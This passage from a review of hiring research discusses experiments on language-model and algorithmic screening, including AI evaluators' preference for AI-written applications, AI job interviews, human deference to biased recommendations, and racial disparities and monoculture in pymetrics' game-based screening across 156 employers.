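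Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five candidates each appeared twice, once with a human summary and once with the evaluating model's summary, and the model chose four of the ten résumés for interviews. The versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. This is an extreme test because the two versions of each candidate differed only in their summaries. In a real pool, differences in experience would often outweigh style.

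Telling the models to ignore whether AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to 30%. Taking a majority vote with two small models reduced the figures more, to 30% and 23%. This second result is less impressive than it looks, because replacing the small models with two coin tosses would still reduce GPT-4o's bias to 41%. Random votes dilute any preference, including a preference for better candidates.

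Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied what happens when every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidates. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run free on their own computers, scored 0.53 points below it. When the evaluators also saw the CVs, the largest average advantage for any model's letters was 0.12 points. By comparison, the stronger candidates' CVs scored an average of 2.25 points higher than the weaker candidates'.

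To measure the effect on a shortlist, the researchers gave the 25 stronger candidates letters from one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst of the 110 possible pairings, about 1.8 more of the stronger candidates dropped out of the top 25 than when everyone used the same model. Scoring noise alone displaced about two, so using different models roughly doubled the number of mistakes in this case. The effect was larger with some evaluators, reaching 3.2 candidates.

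The evaluators mainly rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement and were easy to read. After accounting for such features, which model had written a letter explained almost nothing more. This makes the preference easier to monitor, but the evaluators still reward a close match to the advertisement, which human employers on Freelancer.com came to value less once AI could produce it easily.

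Pagan and colleagues did not include letters written by people, so their results do not measure the disadvantage of writing without AI. They also assigned candidates to jobs by how closely their CVs matched the job descriptions, whereas real applicants choose jobs they think they are suited for.

### From matched résumés to real applicant pools

Matched résumés leave out the differences between real groups of applicants. A filter that rejects anyone with a long gap in their work history would pass a test that changes only the name, because both versions of a résumé have the same gap. It could still reject many more women than men if long gaps were more common among women in the pool. A preference for female names might offset part of that disadvantage, so removing the preference could make the overall impact ratio worse.

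The tests also use general-purpose models with instructions written by researchers. Their results apply most directly to an employer that gives résumés to a chatbot and acts on the answer. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller employers do something like this, but they found no reliable statistics. Commercial screening products may add their own filters and training or hide names, and the people who read the shortlist may follow or override the scores. A result for one model may not apply to its successor, as the changes between OpenAI's models show.

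None of these experiments used PhD applications, which include transcripts and reference letters. The teaching applications are the closest, since they include interviews as well as résumés. A university or employer could run the same kind of test on its own system by changing the names in real files. It would also need to calculate selection rates for the unaltered applications, because differences in marks, work history or writing style affect those rates even if names do not.

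## Field experiments with employers and human reviewers

An employer can learn how rejected applicants would have performed by interviewing some of them at random. Random choice matters because a recruiter would pick the most promising rejected applicants, and the employer would learn little about the rest. When a coin toss decides who gets an interview, any later difference between those interviewed and those not interviewed comes from the interview decision or from chance. The employer can then observe outcomes that Li and colleagues had to estimate in *Hiring as Exploration*.

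### An algorithm that overrode human screeners

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) describes a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years to predict who would receive a job offer. The algorithm predates large language models and relied on facts such as degrees and past employers, plus counts of the words in each résumé.

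The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants. It estimated that roughly 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer, and only these people entered the experiment. Half of them, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the other half went through the usual human screening. The interviewers did not know how each candidate had been chosen.

Under the usual process, about 50% of the 800 got an interview. With the automatic interview the figure was about 80%, because the remaining 20% had withdrawn. The extra 30% are people whom the screeners would have rejected, and the experiment reveals their pass rate:

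pass rate of the extra interviewees = (difference in offer rates) / (difference in interview rates)

If each half had 400 people, the automatic route produced 320 interviews and the usual route 200. Of the 120 extra interviewees, about 44 (37%) passed. Screeners most often rejected such candidates for a lack of qualifications.

Cowgill reports that these candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. This measure is crude, though the company had no bonus tied to it that might have distorted it. The unfinished 2020 draft leaves some of the comparison pass rates blank, and it is unclear whether the 14% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

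The gains came mostly from non-traditional candidates, such as people without a degree from an elite college, a referral or previous work experience. The algorithm also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities, but the draft's section for detailed results by group contains only a heading, so the size of these effects is unknown. Interviewers rated the algorithm's choices higher than the screeners' on leadership and cultural fit, and about the same on general aptitude.

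The algorithm in this experiment could add interviews but not remove them, so the results do not show what happens to strong applicants whom an algorithm scores too low. The extra hires also displaced nobody, because the company made an offer to everyone who passed, whereas a PhD programme with 20 places would have to turn someone else down.

### How inconsistent screeners help an algorithm

The company's engineers had counted everyone the screeners rejected as a failure. A model trained this way can easily copy the screeners' preferences, but Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that the screeners' inconsistency allowed this one to succeed. When a biased screener sometimes makes an exception, perhaps because of a good mood, the exception creates a small accidental experiment, and the algorithm can learn from the result.

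In the model, a screener repeatedly chooses between two candidates, one from a group they favour and one from a group they don't. The candidate from the disfavoured group is more likely to pass the interview, with probability p₁ compared with p₀ for the other, but the screener picks them only a fraction q of the time, where q is at most half. The records show a success only when a candidate was interviewed and passed, so the algorithm estimates the success rate as q × p₁ for the disfavoured group and (1 − q) × p₀ for the favoured one. It then always picks the candidate from the group with the higher estimate.

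Suppose p₁ is 40% and p₀ is 20%.

| How often the screener picks the better candidate | Pass rate with the screener | Algorithm's estimate, disfavoured group | Algorithm's estimate, favoured group | Pass rate with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 16% | 12% | 40% |
| 20% | 24% | 8% | 16% | 20% |

The algorithm unlearns the bias completely with the less consistent screener, but it makes hiring worse with the more consistent one because it turns a strong preference into a fixed rule, removing the occasional exceptions. The algorithm picks the better candidate only if q exceeds p₀/(p₀ + p₁), which is one-third here. If p₁ were only 25%, q would have to exceed 44%.

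Under the same condition, if the two groups were equally good, q would have to exceed one-half, which never happens with a biased screener. An algorithm trained this way can therefore correct a bias against people who are better than their competitors, but not against people who are just as good. In the model, training only on interviewees, as Li and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

Cowgill also shows that the algorithms with the most potential to reduce bias fit past decisions relatively poorly, because those decisions were inconsistent. The designers of several admissions tools reported close agreement with a committee's record as a success, but it may mean that the committee's decisions were too consistent for the software to learn much from them. Cowgill's model assumes that screeners' exceptions are pure noise. If screeners make exceptions for candidates with some strength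 that the records omit, the algorithm will overestimate similar candidates who lack it.

### What cheap cover letters take away

Cowgill's algorithm used the words in a résumé as evidence about the applicant. Language models have since made good wording easy to produce. Economists call an action a costly signal when it is easier for able people than for others, so that employers can infer ability from it. A cover letter tailored to one job used to be such a signal because it took time and only a well-suited applicant found the effort worthwhile. Employers learn little from a tailored letter if anyone can produce one in seconds.

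In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured this change for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, the site that Cui and colleagues also studied. Workers there send a short written proposal and a price. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

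Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on who gets hired by modelling the market as it was before language models and then removing the written signal. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers in the model lost almost nothing, because average wages fell by 5%. These results are simulated for a market with no useful writing, so they are closer to a worst case than to a measurement of AI's actual effect. Without the written signal, employers also choose largely on price, and able workers tended to charge more. PhD applicants do not compete on price, so an admissions committee would have to rely on marks, letters and the applicant's previous university.

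A larger pool may not make up for the lost information. In the earlier example, where scores had a correlation of 0.5 with quality, selecting the top 10% gave an average quality of 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose AI makes applying so easy that ten times as many people apply for the same places, but the correlation falls to 0.3. The selector now takes the top 1%, but their average quality is only 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, which leaves little time to look for other evidence.

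Experiments outside Freelancer.com suggest a smaller loss. According to Columbia Business School, Cowgill and co-authors found that generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standardised passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people. This helps applicants who write their own letters only if recruiters can recognise those letters.

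### Adding an AI interview

Some employers now use AI to collect new evidence about candidates instead of scoring the evidence they already have. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested an interview system developed by micro1, an online recruitment platform. Candidates talk to the AI for 30 to 40 minutes and do a short coding task, and the system rates them on each skill the job requires. The system's prompts are proprietary, and two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1.

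The main trial advertised one job, for a junior software engineer. The first version of the paper reports about 37,000 applicants, and a 2026 revision reports 34,493. The trial randomly assigned about 70% of them to the AI interview and the rest to conventional screening with a résumé score. Recruiters then chose 35 people from each group for a final interview with a human interviewer who did not know which group they came from. In the AI group, 54% of finalists passed, compared with 34% in the conventional group.

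That 20-point difference is based on 70 people, with 19 passing in one group and 12 in the other. Its 95% range runs from about −3 to 43 points, so the estimate is imprecise despite the large number of applicants. The conventional screen was also weak, since 1,400 applicants tied for the top résumé score.

A second experiment provides better evidence that the interview itself is informative. All 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, and the experiment randomized whether their recruiter saw the report on it. Among shortlisted candidates, 46% passed the final interview when the recruiter had seen the report, compared with 29% otherwise. The estimated difference is 17.5 points, with a range of about 1 to 34. Everyone in this comparison had finished the AI interview, so the difference cannot be explained by finishers being more motivated than those who drop out.

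Less experienced applicants seem to gain most. When Aka and colleagues compared the AI's ranking with the résumé ranking, the third of applicants who rose most averaged 2.7 years of experience, and the third who fell most averaged 5.6. Part of this pattern is automatic, because people with low résumé scores have more room to rise. Past data on 4,372 candidates are more convincing. A model using conventional information correctly ranked a junior candidate who had passed the final interview above one who had failed 62% of the time, and adding the AI report raised this to 79%. For more senior jobs, it rose from 78% to 86%. However, micro1's pass rules for the junior job also required two years of relevant experience, which excluded some of the people for whom the interview was most informative.

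The AI interview saved the employer time but took up applicants' time. Aka and colleagues estimate that recruiters' work fell from 160 hours to 82, while about 5,600 applicants spent a total of 3,700 hours being interviewed, or about 40 minutes each. Only 286 of those applicants met the pass rules, and no human considered the other 95% or so any further.

### AI interviews that people evaluate

In a much larger trial, described in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), an AI voice agent conducted job interviews, but human recruiters evaluated every interview alongside a standardised test and made all the decisions. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) reports that their partner was PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that used its own AI interviewer to fill entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications.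 According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), 67,056 of these entered the experiment, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 assigned directly to an AI or a human interviewer. The other applicants in the experiment could choose between the two.

Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human, 18% more likely to start work, and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. Starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same proportion, so people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay as those who started after a human one. If recruiters had merely become more lenient, the extra hires would probably have left sooner, although 30 days is a short test.

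Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews as the human-led ones, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Nearly four in five applicants who had the choice picked the AI, possibly because it was easier to schedule. This trial supports using AI to gather more information for a human reader, but it provides no evidence about letting AI decide which applicants that reader sees.

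### Who drops out of recorded interviews

An extra stage can also change the applicant pool before anyone scores it. In micro1's trial, about three-quarters of those invited to the AI interview never completed it. Men were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to drop out than women, but education, experience, gender and résumé score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 16% of those who dropped out reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who failed the interview and 23% of those who passed. Aka and colleagues conclude that completing the interview mainly reflects how actively someone is looking for work.

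*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of the effect because its trial included a group with no interview. In the trial, 3,296 people applied for American jobs as programmers, web designers or content creators. Most were randomly assigned to a recorded interview, in which applicants answer set questions on a website without an interviewer. Another 94 had a live interview on Zoom, and 667 only had to click a link to say they were still interested. The table shows how many continued.

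| Applicants | No interview | Live interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| Top 10% by CV score | 92% | 71% | 44% |
| Top 10% by experience | 89% | 78% | 36% |

The recorded interview lost more than half of the people who would otherwise have continued. These figures show a similar loss among strong applicants and everyone else, although Aka and colleagues describe it as concentrated among the most qualified. The loss was somewhat larger for the most experienced and about average for those with the best CVs. The employer therefore ends up with a smaller pool that is not noticeably better. The live-interview figures in the lower two rows are based on only a few people.

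Telling applicants that AI rather than a human would assess them lowered completion by only three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered it by six. In a separate survey experiment with 606 people, those invited to a recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live one. They also rated the process as less fair. Applicants who assume the employer can interview everyone at no cost have less reason to think an invitation is worth an hour's effort.

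Women and men were about equally likely to continue when there was no interview, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. This made the remaining pool about five percentage points more male, a result just short of statistical significance. Avery and colleagues found no similar pattern by race.

### AI and human scores for the same interviews

Avery and colleagues then had both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the 1,019 completed interviews. The AI read only the transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. The AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men, while the recruiters scored them 0.11 lower. The AI also gave higher scores to under-represented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, and the recruiters gave them lower ones.

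Men made up 59% of those interviewed, and under-represented minorities 32%. These shares and the make-up of each shortlist are enough to calculate impact ratios.

| Shortlist | Share of men | Impact ratio by gender | Share of under-represented minorities | Impact ratio by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' top 25% | 63% | 0.85 (women lower) | 30% | 0.92 (minorities lower) |
| AI's top 25% | 48% | 0.64 (men lower) | 37% | 0.79 (others lower) |
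| AI's top 10% | 42% | 0.51 (men lower) | 42% | 0.65 (others lower) |

The AI more than reversed the effect of women's higher drop-out rate. But its shortlists, unlike the recruiters', would count as adverse impact against men. The AI's ratios also fell as its threshold rose, as the normal-curve model predicts for a fixed gap in average scores. The table has no separate row for the recruiters' top 10% because it was the same list as their top 25%. Nearly half of the recruiters' scores were between 3 and 4 out of 5, and too many people tied near the top to allow a stricter threshold.

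Whether the AI's shortlist was fairer depends on whether its scores were more accurate. Avery and colleagues checked LinkedIn a year later and found that an AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of having a new job or role, compared with 4 points for a human score. When both scores were in the same model, the human score added almost no predictive power. The recruiters' scores for later questions closely followed their score for the first, and their scores became less predictive as the day went on.

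This is moderate evidence that the AI judged better, but neither score was a good predictor of who found a new job. The AI's score explained about 2% of the variation. Finding a new job shows only that some employer wanted the person. The platform that ran these interviews served more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies, so some applicants may have got their next job partly because the same AI, or one like it, scored them highly again.

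### Whether human reviewers correct the software

Many employers rely on human review to catch software's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They tested how well such review works with 528 people recruited online, and their results cover 1,526 screening tasks. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Two White candidates and two Black, Hispanic or Asian candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

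The researchers controlled how often the AI's recommendations favoured each group. They based the moderate level of bias on the behaviour of real language models. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
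| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Always for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Favouring White candidates 90% of the time means selecting 95% of them and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. The recommendations often influenced even participants who called them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand appeared to increase the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

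The design probably overstates how much professional recruiters would defer to the AI. The four candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate, and they had no stake in the outcome. A harder test of human review would have the AI recommend the weaker candidate. But near-ties are common in large pools, and recommendations have the most influence in those cases.

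Professional screeners also deferred to the algorithm in Cowgill's experiment. When they judged candidates without knowing the algorithm's choice, they agreed with it about 60% of the time, excluding candidates who had withdrawn. When they knew it had recommended an interview, they agreed 85% of the time, although nobody had told them how it worked or how well it performed. Their own ratings added nothing to its predictions of who would pass the interview, so deferring may have improved that company's hiring. If an algorithm were biased, screeners who deferred to it would repeat its mistakes.

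A human review is an independent check only if the reviewer judges the file before seeing the score, as faculty did in New York University's randomised trial. Doing this for every file would mean reading each application in full, which most employers bought the software to avoid.

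## Observation of one vendor's algorithms across 156 employers

After one employer rejects an applicant, the same vendor's software may screen them at the next. Experiments inside a single company provide no evidence about this because they do not follow applicants to other employers. Bommasani and colleagues could follow them because the vendor pymetrics shared its records of 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The agreement allowed pymetrics to ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but not to veto their findings.

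### Games, scores and the 0.5 threshold

Pymetrics scores people on how they play short online games instead of on their résumés. Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as trust, altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. Pymetrics stores the results and reuses them if the person applies for another position at any of its clients within 330 days.

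Each model is trained on current employees in the role and converts an applicant's game results into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means "recommend", and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". Some employers saw three or five categories instead, but the researchers used the two-way split throughout.

The data cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions, an average of 2,404 each. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants on average, which would leave about 1,400 people in a typical pool. That is still far too many to review fully, so employers must have narrowed the list further in ways the records do not show. The records also do not include interviews, hires or job performance, so they cannot be used to determine whether the models chose good workers or how many recommended applicants got a job.

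Bommasani and colleagues treat a "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is reasonable for pools of thousands of applicants, but in research they cite on smaller pools, 18% to 31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half still reached the shortlist.

### How pooling hides disparities

Taken together, the 4.2 million applications show no adverse impact on any racial group. Pymetrics' own researchers had also pooled results and reached the same conclusion. However, when Bommasani and colleagues assess each job separately, in line with US guidelines, the results are different.

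| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

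Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in two ways. Opposite patterns can cancel out, as in Stanford HAI's example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but seldom for finance jobs. A disparity can also shrink when no job favours Black applicants, if they apply more often to jobs where most applicants pass, as the hypothetical figures below show.

| Position | White applicants passing | Black applicants passing | Impact ratio |
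|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 240 of 600 (40%) | 112 of 400 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse | 320 of 400 (80%) | 432 of 600 (72%) | 0.90 |
| Both together | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 544 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.97 |

In the real data, the average impact ratio for Black applicants falls from 0.90 to 0.84 when the researchers calculate it position by position. Part of that fall comes from the method, which compares each group with whichever group did best in that position. Even White applicants, who had the highest rate overall, average 0.96.

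If the algorithms had recommended Black applicants in the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have passed, an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or 25 points. Among positions with a known occupation, adverse impact against Black applicants was more common in computing and mathematics (17% of 48 positions) and in business and finance (14% of 115) than in sales (3% of 64). Adverse impact by gender was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

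Press accounts slightly misstate the main figure. Stanford HAI and Stanford's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) both report that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them. In the paper, 25.9% of Black applicants' applications went to such positions, while 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one.

Stanford HAI also writes that the tools "increase racial bias", which goes further than the evidence. The researchers could not compare pymetrics with how these employers would otherwise have screened the same people. They also cannot tell how much of the gap reflects job-relevant differences, since they had no measure of applicants' quality. Kline, Rose and Walters found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions, but they sent out equivalent résumés, so their figure and the 10.6% measure different things.

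The cause of the disparities is unknown. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone living in poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never gone hungry. Bana also suspects that the models were trained on employees who were not very diverse.

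Pymetrics tried to remove such differences from each model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers examined seven models and found that their training included limits on adverse impact. A model can meet such a limit in the vendor's test data and still produce a disparity among actual applicants, which is a reason to measure selection rates again after deployment. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

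### Multiple tests and missing race data

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant results by luck. If the models treated every group alike, a comparison of Black applicants with one other group would still give a z of 1.96 or more in about 19 of 772 positions. To allow for this, Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, and sorts these from smallest to largest. The i-th smallest of m p-values is then compared with a limit:

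p(i) ≤ 0.05 × i / m

The procedure finds the largest p-value that meets its own limit and counts that result, and all those with smaller p-values, as significant. With 772 tests, the 100th smallest p-value would have to be 0.0065 or less to meet its limit, instead of the usual 0.05. On average, no more than about 5% of the results counted as significant should be false alarms.

The correction reduces the number of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82, and against Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6. Most of the uncorrected results for Hispanic applicants were therefore too weak to distinguish from chance. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may still matter to a regulator, who might investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

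The test is more likely to flag positions with many applicants, so some smaller positions may have had equally large gaps that it could not confirm. The 82 flagged positions received an average of about 490 applications from Black applicants, roughly three times as many as the others, which explains how a tenth of positions could receive a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

About 62% of applicants did not identify themselves as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people had reported theirs. As the researchers expect, the true number of affected applications is very likely higher than their count, because the count leaves out everyone whose race is unknown. The percentages could be too high or too low. For example, employers that allowed the question may have monitored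 their hiring more carefully than the rest.

Geography also limits the legal relevance. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. So for many positions, the four-fifths rule is a common yardstick but was not the applicable law.

### Rejection by every position

The same records show how often an applicant received no recommendation from any position, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% had this result, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Some people will be unlucky everywhere even if the decisions are unrelated, so the researchers calculated the rate to expect in that case. For one person applying to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, it is:

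chance of rejection by all = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If three positions have selection rates of 50%, 60% and 70% and the decisions are independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected from all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. The researchers averaged this figure over all the people who had applied to the same number of positions. For every number of applications, the actual rate of rejection from all positions was higher than this baseline, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

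They then made the same calculation for Kline, Rose and Walters' experiment with fictitious résumés at 108 companies. The table's baseline for pymetrics is approximate because it assumes that every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, which is the average.

| Positions applied to | Pymetrics: rejected by all | Pymetrics: approximate baseline | 108 companies: rejected by all | 108 companies: baseline |
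|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% | 29% | 33% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% | 3% | 6% |

Rejection by all four positions was more common at the 108 companies, because they called back only about a quarter of applicants. But for every number of applications, their results fitted the baseline, as if each company's rejections were independent of the others'. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

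This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally attractive and seldom sent the same résumé to more than one job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted résumés as one applicant if they shared a name and characteristics such as race, gender and club memberships. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who judge them separately will tend to reject the same weak candidates. Employers had almost no such reason to reject the same fictitious applicants.

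In the running example, two selectors' independent scores had a correlation of 0.25, which suggests how much agreement ordinary accuracy could produce. With that correlation and a rejection rate of 41.8%, about 8% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 1% of those who applied to ten. Both rates are well above the baseline, even though the selectors share no software. The observed rates of 10% and 4% are higher still, but the gap at four positions is small. A better comparison would follow real people who applied to employers with unrelated screening methods, but no such data exist at this scale.

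The figure for ten positions is also based on only the 522 applicants who applied to exactly ten, so 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four positions is based on 35,712 applicants. Most people (84%) applied to only one position that used pymetrics, although they may have applied elsewhere.

### How many applications would be enough

To test whether applicants rejected for every position they sought had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers had pymetrics run the stored game results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. This would be impossible with human screeners, but software produces the same output whenever it receives the same input. Of the 939 people with usable results, even the least successful was recommended by 52 models, or 11% of the total.

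Nobody applies to 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they listed the models used for the positions that person had applied to, then added every model that had scored anyone else who had applied to those positions. This increased the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew a random sample of models from each person's list and counted how many people received no recommendation. That share fell below 0.1% with 25 models, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

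The exact number depends on a few people, because 0.1% of 939 is about one person. Most applicants would need far fewer attempts than the one with only 52 recommendations, who would have about a one-in-three chance of getting none from ten models chosen at random from all 495, and about a 6% chance with 25. A recommendation only gets an applicant past the first screen, so getting an interview would take more applications.

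### What a stricter threshold might change

A screen that passes 58% of applicants is lenient compared with admission to a selective PhD programme. If scores were normally distributed, selection rates of 58.3% for White applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants would imply average scores 0.15 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold to pass only 10% of White applicants would then lower the impact ratio from 0.90 to 0.77, and passing only 1% would lower it to 0.67. These estimates are rough because the pooled rates combine hundreds of different models, but the researchers had the scores and could have tested other thresholds directly.

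Systemic rejection would also become more common, though less of it would be due to shared software. If ten unrelated positions each passed 5% of applicants, 60% of people would fail at all ten. A correlation of 0.35 between the positions' scores, roughly what it takes to produce the 10% rate at four pymetrics positions, would raise this to about 70%. Most systemic rejection would therefore come from the shortage of places.

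### Algorithmic monoculture and its critics

Kathleen Creel, another of the study's researchers, defines algorithmic monoculture in Smith as occurring when one algorithm dominates a sector or, more often, when algorithms built in similar ways from similar data make similar decisions. The pymetrics data contain both forms. Different employers shared 42 of the models, but few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. Most of the repeated rejections therefore came from different models applied to the same stored game results.

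Creel's objection to monoculture, summarised in MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), is that a shared model can wrongly reject the same person again and again. Recruiters make different mistakes, so someone wrongly rejected by one may do better with the next. Creel argues that the people shut out could reasonably object to such a system if a cheap alternative exists. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

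Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both use the ranking A, B, C, the first hires A and the second hires B, even though the first passed B over. One candidate is left without a job, as would also happen if the firms used different rankings. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out in either case.

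The same reasoning applies to groups. Separate algorithms could exclude a whole group even if not all of them were biased against it. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a candidate whom every firm ranks second can still miss out if each firm has a different favourite. Monoculture would make it more likely that a whole group went without jobs if every available algorithm put some group at the very bottom, but if none did, the risk could be greater with separate algorithms. They also reject the argument that monoculture denies people a chance. A sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance when the season began, and candidates with different qualifications need not have equal chances.

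The best reply to Hedden and Raghavan is that, even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters whether the same people keep going without one. If 100 people compete for 50 one-year jobs and every firm uses the same unchanging ranking, the same 50 people are unemployed every year. If the jobs were instead assigned at random each year, 50 people would still be unemployed at any time, but only about six would go four years without work. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment damages people's finances and health and makes later interviews less likely, so concentrating the same amount of unemployment on fewer people is worse.

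Hedden and Raghavan anticipate this argument and answer that any good algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also leave the same person unemployed year after year. The first point is less convincing for pymetrics, whose models used the same stored game results for up to 330 days. During that time, a new qualification would not have changed an applicant's score from a given model.

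Their argument about jobs also relies on firms working down a full ranking, so that the next candidate moves up whenever someone is hired. A fixed threshold does not move when someone is hired, and with about 1,400 recommended applicants for a typical position, an employer would have little reason to return to those below 0.5. The case against monoculture is therefore stronger for this kind of screening than for hiring in general. The researchers could not see who found work elsewhere, so they could not tell whether monoculture caused anyone lasting unemployment.

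Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can waste information. In a 2021 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms hire in turn, and each can use its own ranking or a more accurate shared one. Each firm may do better by choosing the shared ranking, yet together they can hire worse people than if both had used their own, because the second firm's separate ranking would have corrected some of the first one's mistakes. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent rankings hired better people than firms sharing one equally noisy ranking. Firms sharing a ranking that averaged all their estimates hired the best people, but building one could require collecting every firm's judgement of every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automating the work.

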